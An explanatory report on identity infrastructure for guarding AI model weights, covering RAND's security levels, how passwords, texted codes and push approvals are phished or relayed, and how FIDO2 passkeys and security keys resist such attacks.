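# Phishing-resistant authentication and identity infrastructure for protecting AI model weights

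## What has to be protected, and who must prove identity to reach it

Phishing-resistant authentication is a way of logging in that works only at the genuine site. An attacker who lures an employee to a fake login page captures nothing that can be used to log in to the real one. Companies that develop AI models use it as part of a larger identity infrastructure, which consists of the accounts, login services, permissions and cryptographic keys that determine which people and programs can reach which systems. Much of what this infrastructure protects is ordinary company data, such as email and source code, but it also protects the weights of trained models, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

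### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model is essentially a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training gradually adjusts until the output is good. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

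A thief skips those costs. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

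A stolen weight file performs as well as the original because it holds the same numbers, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer's monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of training know-how, contrasts stolen weights, which give "immediate, deployable capability", with stolen training techniques, which are valuable only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain them for other purposes.

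The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes their theft somewhat easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. But RAND warns that a thief may not need to take the full-size file. Versions that store each weight in only 4 bits are much smaller and still perform decently. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

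### Why attackers want a login

Developers encrypt stored weights, but an attacker with a stolen login does not have to break the encryption or find a flaw in the software around it. The developer's systems routinely decrypt the weights for researchers who experiment on the model and for the servers that answer customers' questions, and they will do the same for anyone who appears to be an authorised user. A company cannot keep the weights offline, because a commercial model has to be available at all hours.

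Stealing a login also takes less skill than most of the alternatives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security and AI experts to rate how feasible various attacks were for adversaries of different strengths. The experts judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials (passwords or keys left where outsiders can find them) and use social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). These methods succeed mainly through human and organisational failures by the defender. The ratings concern training know-how, which is scattered across laptops, documents and conversations, so they overstate how easily an amateur could reach weights on a guarded server. They are a better guide to the first step of an attack, since an employee's password is equally easy to steal whatever the thief wants it for.

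### From a laptop to the weights

How far an attacker can get with a stolen credential depends on what the systems behind it check. Suppose a researcher wants to run an experiment on a trained model. The route below is a composite of the measures that RAND describes, and the details will differ between companies.

Authentication establishes who is asking for access. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the process by which a person proves that they possess and control the "authenticators" tied to an account, such as a password or a device. Authorisation is the decision about what that person may then do. Software usually makes this decision automatically, based on the account's attributes.

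The researcher unlocks a company laptop with a password or a fingerprint. This normally proves the researcher's identity only to the laptop itself. The laptop may also have to prove that it is a company device in a secure state before it can join the internal network. At RAND's second security level and above, the laptop holds no weights, because the benchmark confines them to servers.

To log in, the researcher opens an internal application in a browser, which is redirected to the identity provider, the service that checks logins for many applications. There the researcher presents authentication factors, of which NIST recognises three types: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a security key, which is a small device holding a cryptographic key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires more than one type. A password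 followed by a PIN does not qualify, since both are things the user knows.

If the factors are correct, the identity provider sends the application an assertion, which is a statement that this user has authenticated. The application accepts the assertion and never handles the password. This arrangement, called single sign-on, gives users access to many applications with one login, and the company defends one login system instead of dozens. All of those applications then depend on the identity provider to authenticate users correctly.

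After the researcher logs in, the application issues a session token, a piece of data the browser stores and attaches to each later request. Without it, the researcher would have to log in again at every click. Until the token expires, it is the proof of identity, and the application does not ask again for the password or the security key unless the company has set it to.

**The cluster.** Experiments on a large model run on a cluster, a group of linked servers with specialised processors. The researcher connects from the internal network, or from elsewhere through an encrypted connection to it, and proves identity with a key or a certificate (a signed digital document that ties a key to its holder). The experiment often then runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, because it may run overnight on many machines with nobody present to touch a security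 key. A service account proves its identity with a secret key, a token or a certificate that the program can read, so MFA as people use it does not apply.

The program requests the weights from the storage system, which identifies the account from its credential and checks whether that account may read the file. This check, called authorisation, protects the weights only as well as the list of permissions restricts access. RAND's benchmarks start from the principle of least privilege, under which each account has only the access its work needs.

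The weight file comes back from storage encrypted, and its decryption key is held in a key management system, a separate service that keeps keys out of ordinary files and makes them available only to accounts with permission. RAND specifies that using the key should also require authentication, so that an intruder who gets past the storage permission is left with unreadable data. This extra check does not stop a thief who has a service account credential that both the storage system and the key management system accept.

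An attacker can enter this route partway through. With a stolen session token, they can skip the login, and with a stolen service account key, they may not need to compromise a researcher's account at all. Strong proof of identity at one step therefore protects the weights only to the extent that an attacker cannot enter at another.

### RAND's five security levels

How strong each proof of identity has to be depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. It placed each defensive measure in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack that the measure defends against, then adjusted the lists in repeated rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has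 every measure from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Upper limit of their resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
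| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support |

RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations, which is a weaker claim than the table's heading suggests. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It also describes the lists of measures as a means of calibration, not a standard that a company can comply with.

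The first three levels use different kinds of identity measures. At SL1, a company uses single sign-on to reduce the number of ways into its systems and requires MFA for every device and account with sensitive access. The factors are usually a password plus a text message or an authentication app. A log records which account opened the weights and when.

SL2 introduces a category that RAND calls sensitive interactions, which covers direct access to the weights, any code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. For these interactions, employees must authenticate with FIDO, the family of open standards behind phishing-resistant login, or with a hardware security key, and must reauthenticate at short intervals. The company records every such interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. This makes tampering harder, but if a thief uses a stolen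 account, the log will show the victim's name.

Starting at SL3, the rules also account for the possibility that someone who logs in correctly may still be a threat. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code (multiparty authorisation), and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. Nobody keeps permanent access. Stronger authentication could not replace these rules, because the person they restrain may have logged in under their own identity.

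RAND also matches SL1 through SL4 to four stages of adopting zero trust. Under zero trust, being inside the company network gives a user or device no access, and the system checks each request as if an intruder were already inside. The stages come from the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which names them Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. At the Traditional stage, a company sets permissions by hand and applies least privilege only when it creates an account. By the Advanced stage, it manages identity centrally and changes permissions according to risk.

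At the Traditional stage of zero trust maturity, an organisation may use either passwords or MFA, according to CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare. The Initial stage requires a check on attributes such as the user's location, as well as MFA, which may still use a password as one factor. An organisation begins to use phishing-resistant MFA for all identities only at the Advanced stage.

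Comparing the two schemes reveals a gap at SL2. RAND's benchmark requires a FIDO login for anything that touches the weights, but the Initial stage lets the same employee open email or a chat application with a password and a texted code. A company can meet SL2 and still have many accounts that a phisher can take over. Whether that endangers the weights depends on what an intruder can reach from those accounts.

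### What "baseline" means

For protecting weights, "baseline" means roughly SL2, the lowest level at which RAND calls for FIDO or hardware keys. SL2 consists mainly of established good practice applied everywhere without exceptions, so a company can reach it with products already on the market. Developers may already be close to this level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This is an informed guess, since the speaker added that no company says so publicly.

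The SL2 baseline should stop a professional criminal who tries many companies and moves on from the difficult ones, and a capable hacking group for which the company is a low priority. SL3 addresses attacks in which such a group targets the company for months, as well as any attack by an employee. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A researcher who decides to steal the weights already has the laptop, the security key and the permissions, and can legitimately pass every check on the way to them.

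RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted to include slightly more and others slightly less. Above SL3 they disagreed fundamentally, including over how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same pattern at the lower levels, with 20 experts and a different asset.

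This agreement is a good reason to treat SL2 as the minimum. It is weaker evidence of how well SL2 works, because it rests on professional judgement rather than a comparison of break-ins at companies with and without the measures. RAND's experts also agreed less on which measures provide most of the protection than on which to include.

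## How passwords, text-message codes and push approvals are defeated

An attacker who takes over an email or chat account for which SL2 doesn't require a FIDO login can read internal documents, pose as a colleague and look for ways to gain further access.

Five login methods are common on such accounts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, another part of its digital identity guidelines, limits how long most of these proofs may stay valid.

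| Login method | What the user supplies | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | A memorised secret | Until someone changes it |
| Text-message code | At least six digits, sent to a phone number | At most 10 minutes, for one use |
| App-generated code | Usually six digits, calculated on the phone | Usually 30 seconds, for one use; NIST allows two minutes plus a margin for slow clocks and typing |
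| Push approval | A tap on "approve" in a phone app | At most 10 minutes, for one login |
| Push approval with number matching | A number copied from the login screen into the app | At most 10 minutes, for one login |

None of these proofs depends on the address of the site that requests it. A password or code is the same string wherever the user types it. A tap on "approve" confirms that the user agreed to a login but doesn't identify the page the user was looking at. NIST does not class any of the five as phishing-resistant.

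### Guessed, reused and stolen passwords

An attacker who guesses passwords at a login page gets few tries per account. NIST requires the service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures, and to reject new passwords that are common or known to have leaked. Attackers avoid the limit on failures by password spraying, which means trying one or two likely passwords on thousands of accounts, so that no account comes near 100 failures.

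Attackers don't need to guess a password that someone has reused. They steal a list of email addresses and passwords from a shop or a forum, then try each pair on other sites. Other attackers buy passwords that malware has copied from employees' computers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes a market in which brokers sell working logins for particular companies. The board was a US government panel that investigated major incidents. Lapsus$ was a loosely organised extortion group that included teenagers. In 2021 and 2022 it broke into well-defended companies without using any previously unknown software flaw.

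A long password that the employee uses nowhere else protects against guessing and password reuse, but not against a fake login page, because the employee types the whole password into it. NIST tells services not to force regular password changes, so a stolen password can work for years if nobody notices the theft.

### Text-message codes and SIM swapping

When a service texts a code as a second factor, an attacker needs more than a stolen password to log in. Guessing the code is very unlikely to work, because 100 tries at a six-digit number have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST does not let the service reset the count of failed tries when it sends a new code. Attackers therefore try to intercept the code.

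Carriers routinely transfer phone numbers to new SIM cards for customers who have replaced a phone. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the carrier to transfer the victim's number to a card in the criminal's own phone, which then receives the codes that services text to that number.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Lapsus$ first collected the victim's name, number and carrier account details. Its members hijacked the accounts of carrier employees and contractors, and used the carrier's customer management tools to transfer the number to their phone. When they then started a login or an account recovery at the service they wanted to enter, the code arrived on that phone. Recovery is the more dangerous of the two because, if a company lets people reset a forgotten password with a texted code, whoever controls the number does not need the password.

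The victim of a SIM swap makes no mistake that training could prevent. But the attack takes money or effort. Lapsus$ advertised payments of up to $20,000 a week to carrier insiders who would perform swaps. That is twice what RAND allows an SL2 attacker for a whole operation, although one insider could serve many attacks. Extra safeguards at the carrier can block the attack, as they did when Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts associated with FBI and Defense Department personnel.

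The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, against 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing. These figures cover only what victims reported and measure harm in money lost, so they are of little use for estimating how often a SIM swap gives an attacker access to a company. The low count relative to phishing suggests that attackers use SIM swapping on selected targets, which would include employees with access to valuable systems.

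Criminals can also intercept texts and calls through flaws in Signaling System 7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange calls and messages. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks texted codes below every other form of MFA and recommends them only as a last resort. Codes sent over the phone network are the only method that NIST currently lists as "restricted", which means that an organisation using them must explicitly accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for when NIST stops permitting them.

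### App-generated codes and the relay attack

An authenticator app avoids the phone network. When the employee sets it up, the app and the login service each store a copy of the same secret key. Both then combine the key with the current time to calculate a short code, and the service checks that the code the employee enters matches its own. Because the code is never sent to the phone, a criminal who has taken over the employee's phone number doesn't receive it.

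The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations using app-based or token-based MFA were among the most resilient to Lapsus$ and similar groups. The finding is based on interviews and written answers, and only six of the twelve targeted organisations the board contacted took part.

The app calculates the six-digit code from only the key and the time, not the site's address, so it displays the same code whether the employee is looking at the real login page or a copy. In a relay attack, also called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, the attacker runs a fake site that passes everything the victim enters to the real site while the victim is still logging in.

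Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes the order of events in a relay service that criminals could rent. The times below are illustrative and are based on a code that changes every 30 seconds.

| Time | Victim | Fake site | Real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Types a username and password | Passes them on immediately | Accepts the password |
| 1 second | Sees a request for a code | Displays the same request as the real site | Asks for a code |
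| 10 seconds | Opens the app and finds a code with 20 seconds left | Waits | Waits |
| 16 seconds | Types the code | Passes it on immediately | Receives the code with about 14 seconds left |
| 17 seconds | Has finished logging in, as far as they can tell | Receives the session token and keeps it | Finds the code correct and unused, and issues a session token |

The code's short life does not stop the relay, which adds perhaps a second to the login. The victim would have spent almost all of the 17 seconds anyway on steps such as finding the phone and typing. If a company made its codes expire fast enough to stop the relay, its employees would not have time to log in normally.

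Making codes single-use does not stop a relay either. It stops an attacker who records a code and tries it after the victim has logged in, but in a relay the code reaches the real site only once, through the attacker's connection. The site sends the session token back along that connection, giving the attacker a working session that can survive a later password change.

Texted codes and push approvals fail in the same way. The fake site passes the password to the real site, which sends a prompt to the victim's phone. The victim has just tried to log in, so they expect the prompt and approve it.

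The remaining defense is the employee's attention to the address bar. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). Lists of known phishing sites help somewhat, but Microsoft found that the web addresses in these campaigns often lasted only 24 to 72 hours.

Relay attacks have been common for several years. Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) reported a campaign that had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021. The rented service Tycoon2FA appeared in August 2023, and campaigns using it eventually sent tens of millions of messages to over 500,000 organisations each month. These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many succeeded.

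Tycoon2FA's price may matter more than its volume. Microsoft saw a month's access on sale from $350, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker at SL1, and the service let customers with little technical skill run a relay. Code-based MFA is therefore unreliable even against the weakest class of attacker in RAND's scheme, if that attacker can get an employee to open a link.

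Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it had worked with other companies and Europol to disrupt Tycoon2FA's infrastructure. Two months later, Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) described another relay campaign, whose messages used accusations about employees' conduct and repeated deadlines to hurry people into logging in.

### Push approvals and MFA fatigue

With push approval, the user doesn't have to type a code. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes the usual sequence: the user enters a username and password, the identity provider sends a notification to the user's phone, and the user taps to approve. The login can come from any computer, so an attacker who has the password can trigger the prompt.

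In MFA fatigue attacks, also called push bombing, attackers enter a stolen password over and over, and each attempt sends the user another approval prompt. CISA describes users receiving hundreds of prompts in a short period. Some people eventually tap "approve" by accident or to make the prompts stop, and others assume that one must be genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers sometimes sent the prompts late at night.

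An intruder got into the ride-hailing company Uber through push approvals in September 2022. Uber said in its *Security update* (2022) that the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and the contractor received an approval request each time and eventually accepted one.

According to HotHardware's *Uber Is Looking Into Massive Security Breach*, the attacker sent prompts for more than an hour, then messaged the victim on WhatsApp, claiming to be from Uber's IT department, and said that accepting would stop the prompts. Uber's account does not mention this message. Motherboard's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* also reports it, based on a screenshot of a chat between the hacker and a security expert. Both versions appear to come from the attacker, who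 had a reason to exaggerate, but the trick is consistent with other cases in which the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers posed as help desk staff in chat messages.

The approval connected the attacker to Uber's internal network. According to HotHardware, the attacker said they scanned that network and found, in scripts on a shared drive, an administrator's login for the system Uber used to manage its most powerful accounts. Uber confirmed only that the attacker accessed several other employee accounts and gained elevated permissions on tools including Google's office software and the chat service Slack. The attacker downloaded some Slack messages and information from a finance tool, and could open the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws to Uber.

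With its investigation still under way, Uber had found no sign that the attacker changed its code or reached the systems that run its apps, the databases of sensitive user information or the customer data in its cloud storage. If the attacker's version of events is right, a password left in a script contributed more to the damage than the contractor's approval of the login request, since the contractor's account alone would have given much less access.

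Sending repeated push prompts raises an attacker's chance of getting an approval. If each prompt independently has a 1% chance of approval, the chance that the user refuses all of 100 prompts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one approval. That chance is just under 10% with 10 prompts and about 50% with 69.

The 1% is close to a figure that Microsoft has published. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. But this figure describes differences between people, and doesn't measure how likely the same person is to accept a fiftieth prompt.

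A real user's responses to repeated prompts are probably not independent. If one person in a hundred approves everything and the rest approve nothing, sending 100 prompts to one employee succeeds only 1% of the time, the same as sending one. On the other hand, someone who has refused 50 prompts at two in the morning may be more likely to accept the next out of annoyance, and a message claiming to be from IT raises the chance further. The user may also report the prompts, which lets the company change the password and end the attack. The 63% figure fits better when an attacker has 100 employees' passwords and sends each employee one prompt, because different people's responses are closer to independent.

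The service sends a prompt only after someone has entered the correct password, so a prompt that the employee did not cause usually means the password has leaked. CISA therefore advises companies to investigate refused prompts, and NIST recommends limiting how many prompts a service sends before the next successful login.

### What number matching fixes

With number matching, the login page displays a number that the user must type into the phone app to approve the login. In an MFA fatigue attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the employee who receives the prompt does not know it and cannot approve the login by reflex. Sending more prompts does not improve the attacker's odds much, because each one requires a new number.

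Weinert reported in a post that number matching, combined with showing users the login's location and application, eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. The post gives no sample size, and Microsoft sells the product, but the result is believable given how these features work.

The user must type the number. NIST no longer accepts a version in which the phone and the login page both show a number and the user confirms that they match, because people approve without comparing them. It also rejects versions that let the user pick the number from a short list, because the user can guess correctly.

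Number matching does not stop a relay. The real site displays its number to the fake site, which is the one logging in, and the fake site copies the number onto its own page. The victim types it into the genuine app and approves the attacker's login. Microsoft lists number matching among the prompts that Tycoon2FA reproduced. The location display may reveal the attack if it names a distant city, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers used commercial VPN services to appear near their targets.

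An attacker can also tell the victim which number to type. The attacker who messaged Uber's contractor on WhatsApp would only have had to add the two digits to the message. A phone call works as well, and callers posing as IT staff became a common way into companies in 2025 and 2026. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet move to phishing-resistant MFA.

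## How security keys and passkeys resist phishing

A relay attack defeats codes and push approvals because they work just as well through a fake site as through the real one. FIDO2 replaces them with a digital signature. The employee's device signs with a key that it uses for only one site, and the signature covers the address of the page that requested it.

FIDO2 combines two protocols. WebAuthn covers the exchange between a website and the browser, and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the exchange between the browser and the authenticator. The authenticator is the device or program that holds the user's keys, such as a security key in a USB port, a chip in a laptop or phone, or a password manager. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made the third version of WebAuthn a full standard in August 2026. The steps below follow W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the first draft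 of the fourth version.

### Registration

An employee registers an authenticator once with each site. In a company that uses single sign-on, the most important site is the identity provider.

1. The site sends the browser a challenge (a random number at least 16 bytes long), the account's details, a site identifier and a list of signature algorithms that it accepts. The site identifier is a domain name, such as ailab.example.
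2. The browser checks that the page making the request belongs to that domain.
3. The employee touches the security key, or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint. The authenticator then generates a new pair of keys for this account at this site. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.
4. The authenticator records which site identifier the private key belongs to and returns the public key. The site stores the public key with the employee's account.

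The site never holds a secret that can log anyone in. A thief who copies its database gets public keys, which cannot be used to make signatures. The employee also cannot reuse a credential across sites, as people do with passwords, because the authenticator creates a different key pair for each site.

### Login

At each login the site sends a fresh challenge, and the browser repeats the domain check. The site identifier must be the page's own domain or a parent of it, so a page at login.ailab.example can request a signature for ailab.example. The browser then writes a short record, called clientDataJSON in the standard, that contains the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin, meaning its web address up to the first slash after the domain. The browser fills in the origin itself, and the page cannot alter it.

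The browser runs this record through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash. It sends the hash and the site identifier to the authenticator, which ignores every credential that belongs to another site. After the employee touches the key, the authenticator assembles some data of its own and signs the two parts together:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData || SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

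The symbol || means that one part directly follows the other. In an ordinary login, the authenticator's data is 37 bytes, so the whole signed message is 69 bytes.

| Signed part | Length | Contents | What the site checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 of the site identifier | It matches the hash of the site's own identifier |
| Flags | 1 byte | Yes-or-no answers, including "user present" and "user verified" | The user was present, and verified if the site requires it |
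| Counter | 4 bytes | A count that rises with each signature, or a constant zero | It has risen since the last login |
| Client data hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 of the browser's record | The record shows a login, the challenge that the site issued and an origin that it expects |

The site then uses the stored public key to check the signature over all 69 bytes.

"User present" means somebody touched the device, which makes it harder for malware to use a plugged-in key unnoticed. "User verified" means the authenticator also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. A site that requires this flag gets two factors from one device, and the PIN is never sent to the site. The counter helps detect copied keys, since two copies in use will eventually produce numbers out of order. W3C treats such a mismatch as a signal, not proof, because a malfunction can also cause one.

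### A relay attempt, step by step

Suppose a lab's login page is at login.ailab.example and its site identifier is ailab.example. An attacker registers ailab-login.example, copies the page and sends a researcher the link. When the researcher opens the link, the attacker's server starts a login at the real site, receives a challenge and passes it to the researcher's browser.

The fake page has to specify a site identifier. If it specifies ailab.example, the browser compares that with the page's address. The page isn't at ailab.example or one of its subdomains, so the browser returns a security error and the security key never receives the request. This check defeats an ordinary relay whether or not the researcher notices the extra word in the address.

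The attacker could instead name ailab-login.example. The browser allows this because the page belongs to that domain, but the authenticator returns an error because it has no credential for a site where the researcher never registered.

The attack would fail even if a faulty authenticator ignored the site identifier and signed with the lab's key. The browser's record would contain the genuine challenge but the phishing site's origin, https://ailab-login.example, so the real site would reject it. If the attacker changed the origin to the real site's, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. W3C requires sites to check the origin as another layer of protection against such failures.

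Companies can weaken the domain check. A company with several domains can publish a list of other sites allowed to use its credentials. The browser fetches the list from the genuine domain, so an attacker cannot add a lookalike without controlling part of that domain. Subdomains carry more risk, because any page under ailab.example can request a signature for ailab.example. If an attacker can run code on a neglected subdomain, the browser's check passes, and only a strict list of accepted origins at the login server can block the attack. W3C warns that malicious code on the login page can void all of WebAuthn's guarantees.

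### Binding to a name and binding to a connection

NIST treats phishing resistance as a property of the protocol, which must prevent an impostor from obtaining the user's secrets or any valid proof made from them. How the user reached the impostor, whether through an email or a search result, is irrelevant. Codes that the user copies by hand are not phishing-resistant because nothing links them to the session in which the user types them.

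WebAuthn uses one of the two technical bases the definition allows, which NIST calls verifier name binding. The proof is valid only for a site with a particular domain name. The browser verifies that name using the site's certificate, which must be signed by a certificate authority the browser trusts. If an attacker tricked an authority into issuing a certificate for ailab.example and could also redirect the researcher's traffic, the browser would accept the attacker's site as the real one. All the checks above would pass, and the attacker could relay the signature.

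Channel binding closes that gap by linking the proof to one encrypted connection. The authenticator signs data unique to the victim's connection to the fake site, so the signature fails on the attacker's separate connection to the real site, even if the attacker holds a certificate with the real site's name. NIST therefore considers channel binding the more secure of the two methods, although both satisfy its definition of phishing resistance.

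A smart card holds the private key for an employee's client certificate. While the browser sets up its encrypted connection to the server, the card signs the setup messages exchanged so far, which differ for every connection. The server checks the signature, then checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate. US government staff log in this way with their identity cards.

FIDO keys could once bind to the connection too, through a browser feature called Token Binding. Most major browser vendors have since withdrawn it, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the FIDO standards. A company that wants channel binding will therefore probably need client certificates, an authority to issue them, and a way for every laptop to use them.

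Certificates are easier to revoke when someone leaves the company or loses a device. The company can put the certificate on a central revocation list that every server checks. FIDO has no such list, so someone must remove the credential at each site where it is registered. Single sign-on reduces that to one removal for all the applications behind the identity provider.

For most companies, having either kind of phishing resistance matters more than the extra protection of channel binding, because obtaining a fraudulent certificate and redirecting a victim's traffic is far harder than renting a relay service. Channel binding matters more for a developer that expects attacks from states.

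### Hardware-bound and synchronised passkeys

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential. The private key of a hardware-bound passkey stays in the security key or chip that created it, while that of a synchronised passkey is copied through a cloud account to the user's other devices. Both types resist the relay described above in the same way, because the browser and the site perform the same checks.

An attacker who takes over a cloud account may also gain the passkeys stored in it. Suppose a researcher keeps their passkey for the lab in a personal cloud account, and an attacker gets in through the provider's account recovery process. If recovery also unlocks the keys, the attacker can load the passkey onto their own phone and log in to the lab. The signature is valid, and the origin is correct because the attacker is visiting the real site. The lab's login may then be no more secure than a personal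 account the lab does not control.

NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* lists ways to reduce this risk. The provider can store keys only in encrypted form, under a secret that the user holds and the provider does not know. The company can require managed accounts, which restrict recovery and stop employees from copying keys to unapproved devices or, in products that allow it, sharing them with other people. NIST still excludes synchronised passkeys from its highest assurance level, because that level requires keys that cannot be exported and synchronised passkeys can be copied to another device.

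A site can also refuse synced passkeys. The signed data includes one flag that shows whether a passkey can be backed up to another device and another that shows whether a backup currently exists. A company that wants only hardware-bound passkeys can reject any credential with the first flag set. But the authenticator sets that flag itself, so a software authenticator could leave it unset even for a passkey that can be backed up.

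At registration, the authenticator can supply an attestation, which is a statement that identifies its model and is signed with a key that its manufacturer controls. The company can then accept only models that it knows keep their keys in hardware. Attestation does not prove whose device it is, so an attacker who interferes with registration could enrol a genuine security key of an approved model.

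Hardware-bound passkeys are easier to lose. Users must also register each device separately at every service, and do it again whenever they replace one (Bicakci, Varli and colleagues, *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators*, 2026). WebAuthn provides no way to back up a private key, so W3C recommends registering several authenticators on each account. An employee might keep one security key on a key ring and another in a safe. Someone who loses their only key must go through the company's recovery process, which attackers can also use.

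Synchronised passkeys largely avoid this problem and cost nothing to distribute, so they can be the safer choice for large groups of people if the realistic alternative is a texted code. NIST similarly argues that a strict attestation requirement on public websites would push users towards methods that can be phished.

The case for hardware keys is strongest for employees who can access the weights. This group is small enough that the company can afford two keys for each person, and with hardware keys their security doesn't depend on the cloud provider's recovery process. For everyone else, synchronised passkeys in managed accounts would close most of the gap that SL2 leaves around email and chat.

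Bicakci and colleagues propose a compromise in which the cloud stores only encrypted passkeys and a smart card supplies the key to decrypt them. In their prototype, the card's step in unlocking the passkeys took an average of 42 milliseconds, so the card adds little delay. A thief who took over the cloud account would get unreadable data, but the user would again have to avoid losing a card.

### What happened in practice, 2017 to 2022

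The best-known measurements of how well security keys work predate the polished relay services that criminals can now rent. This affects the results for codes and prompts more than the results for keys.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) studied real attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. Google challenged suspicious logins by asking for extra proof of identity. The study covered 300,000 attempts by bots, 50,867 challenges to phishers who had stolen passwords, and 453 challenges to attackers targeting 214 particular accounts. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers did not pass, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

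| Extra proof | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Two attempts, both blocked |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code from an app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few to report |
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Place of last login | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | Too few to report |

The 100% figure for security keys is often quoted without its margin of error of 28 percentage points, which corresponds to about 12 attempts by the usual formula for a percentage. Keys that blocked only 78% of phishing attempts would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 12. Google's summary of the study, *New research* (2019), adds that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but it does not report how many such users attackers tried to phish.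 These numbers alone would be weak evidence, and the stronger reason to expect keys to work is that the protocol gives the phisher nothing to relay.

The figures for the other methods come from much larger samples, but they probably overstate how well those methods work today. Doerfler and colleagues attributed most of the successful phishing to attackers who relayed codes or persuaded victims to tap a prompt. Few phishers seem to have used either tactic in 2018. Services now relay codes automatically, so a texted code is unlikely to stop 96% of phishing attempts.

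Google's evidence from its own staff covers far more people. In 2018 the company said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Google didn't publish the number of phishing attempts or a comparison with a similar company, and a firm can only report the takeovers it notices. Still, a company that size attracts constant phishing, so a year or more without a known success is unlikely to be luck.

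In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages to employees of many companies, with links to copies of the companies' login pages. Some employees at Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, entered their passwords, and the attackers got into internal systems and accessed the data of 209 customers.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described a very similar attack on its staff at about the same time. At least 76 employees received the messages, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The attackers tried to log in with those passwords but failed because Cloudflare's login required a security key.

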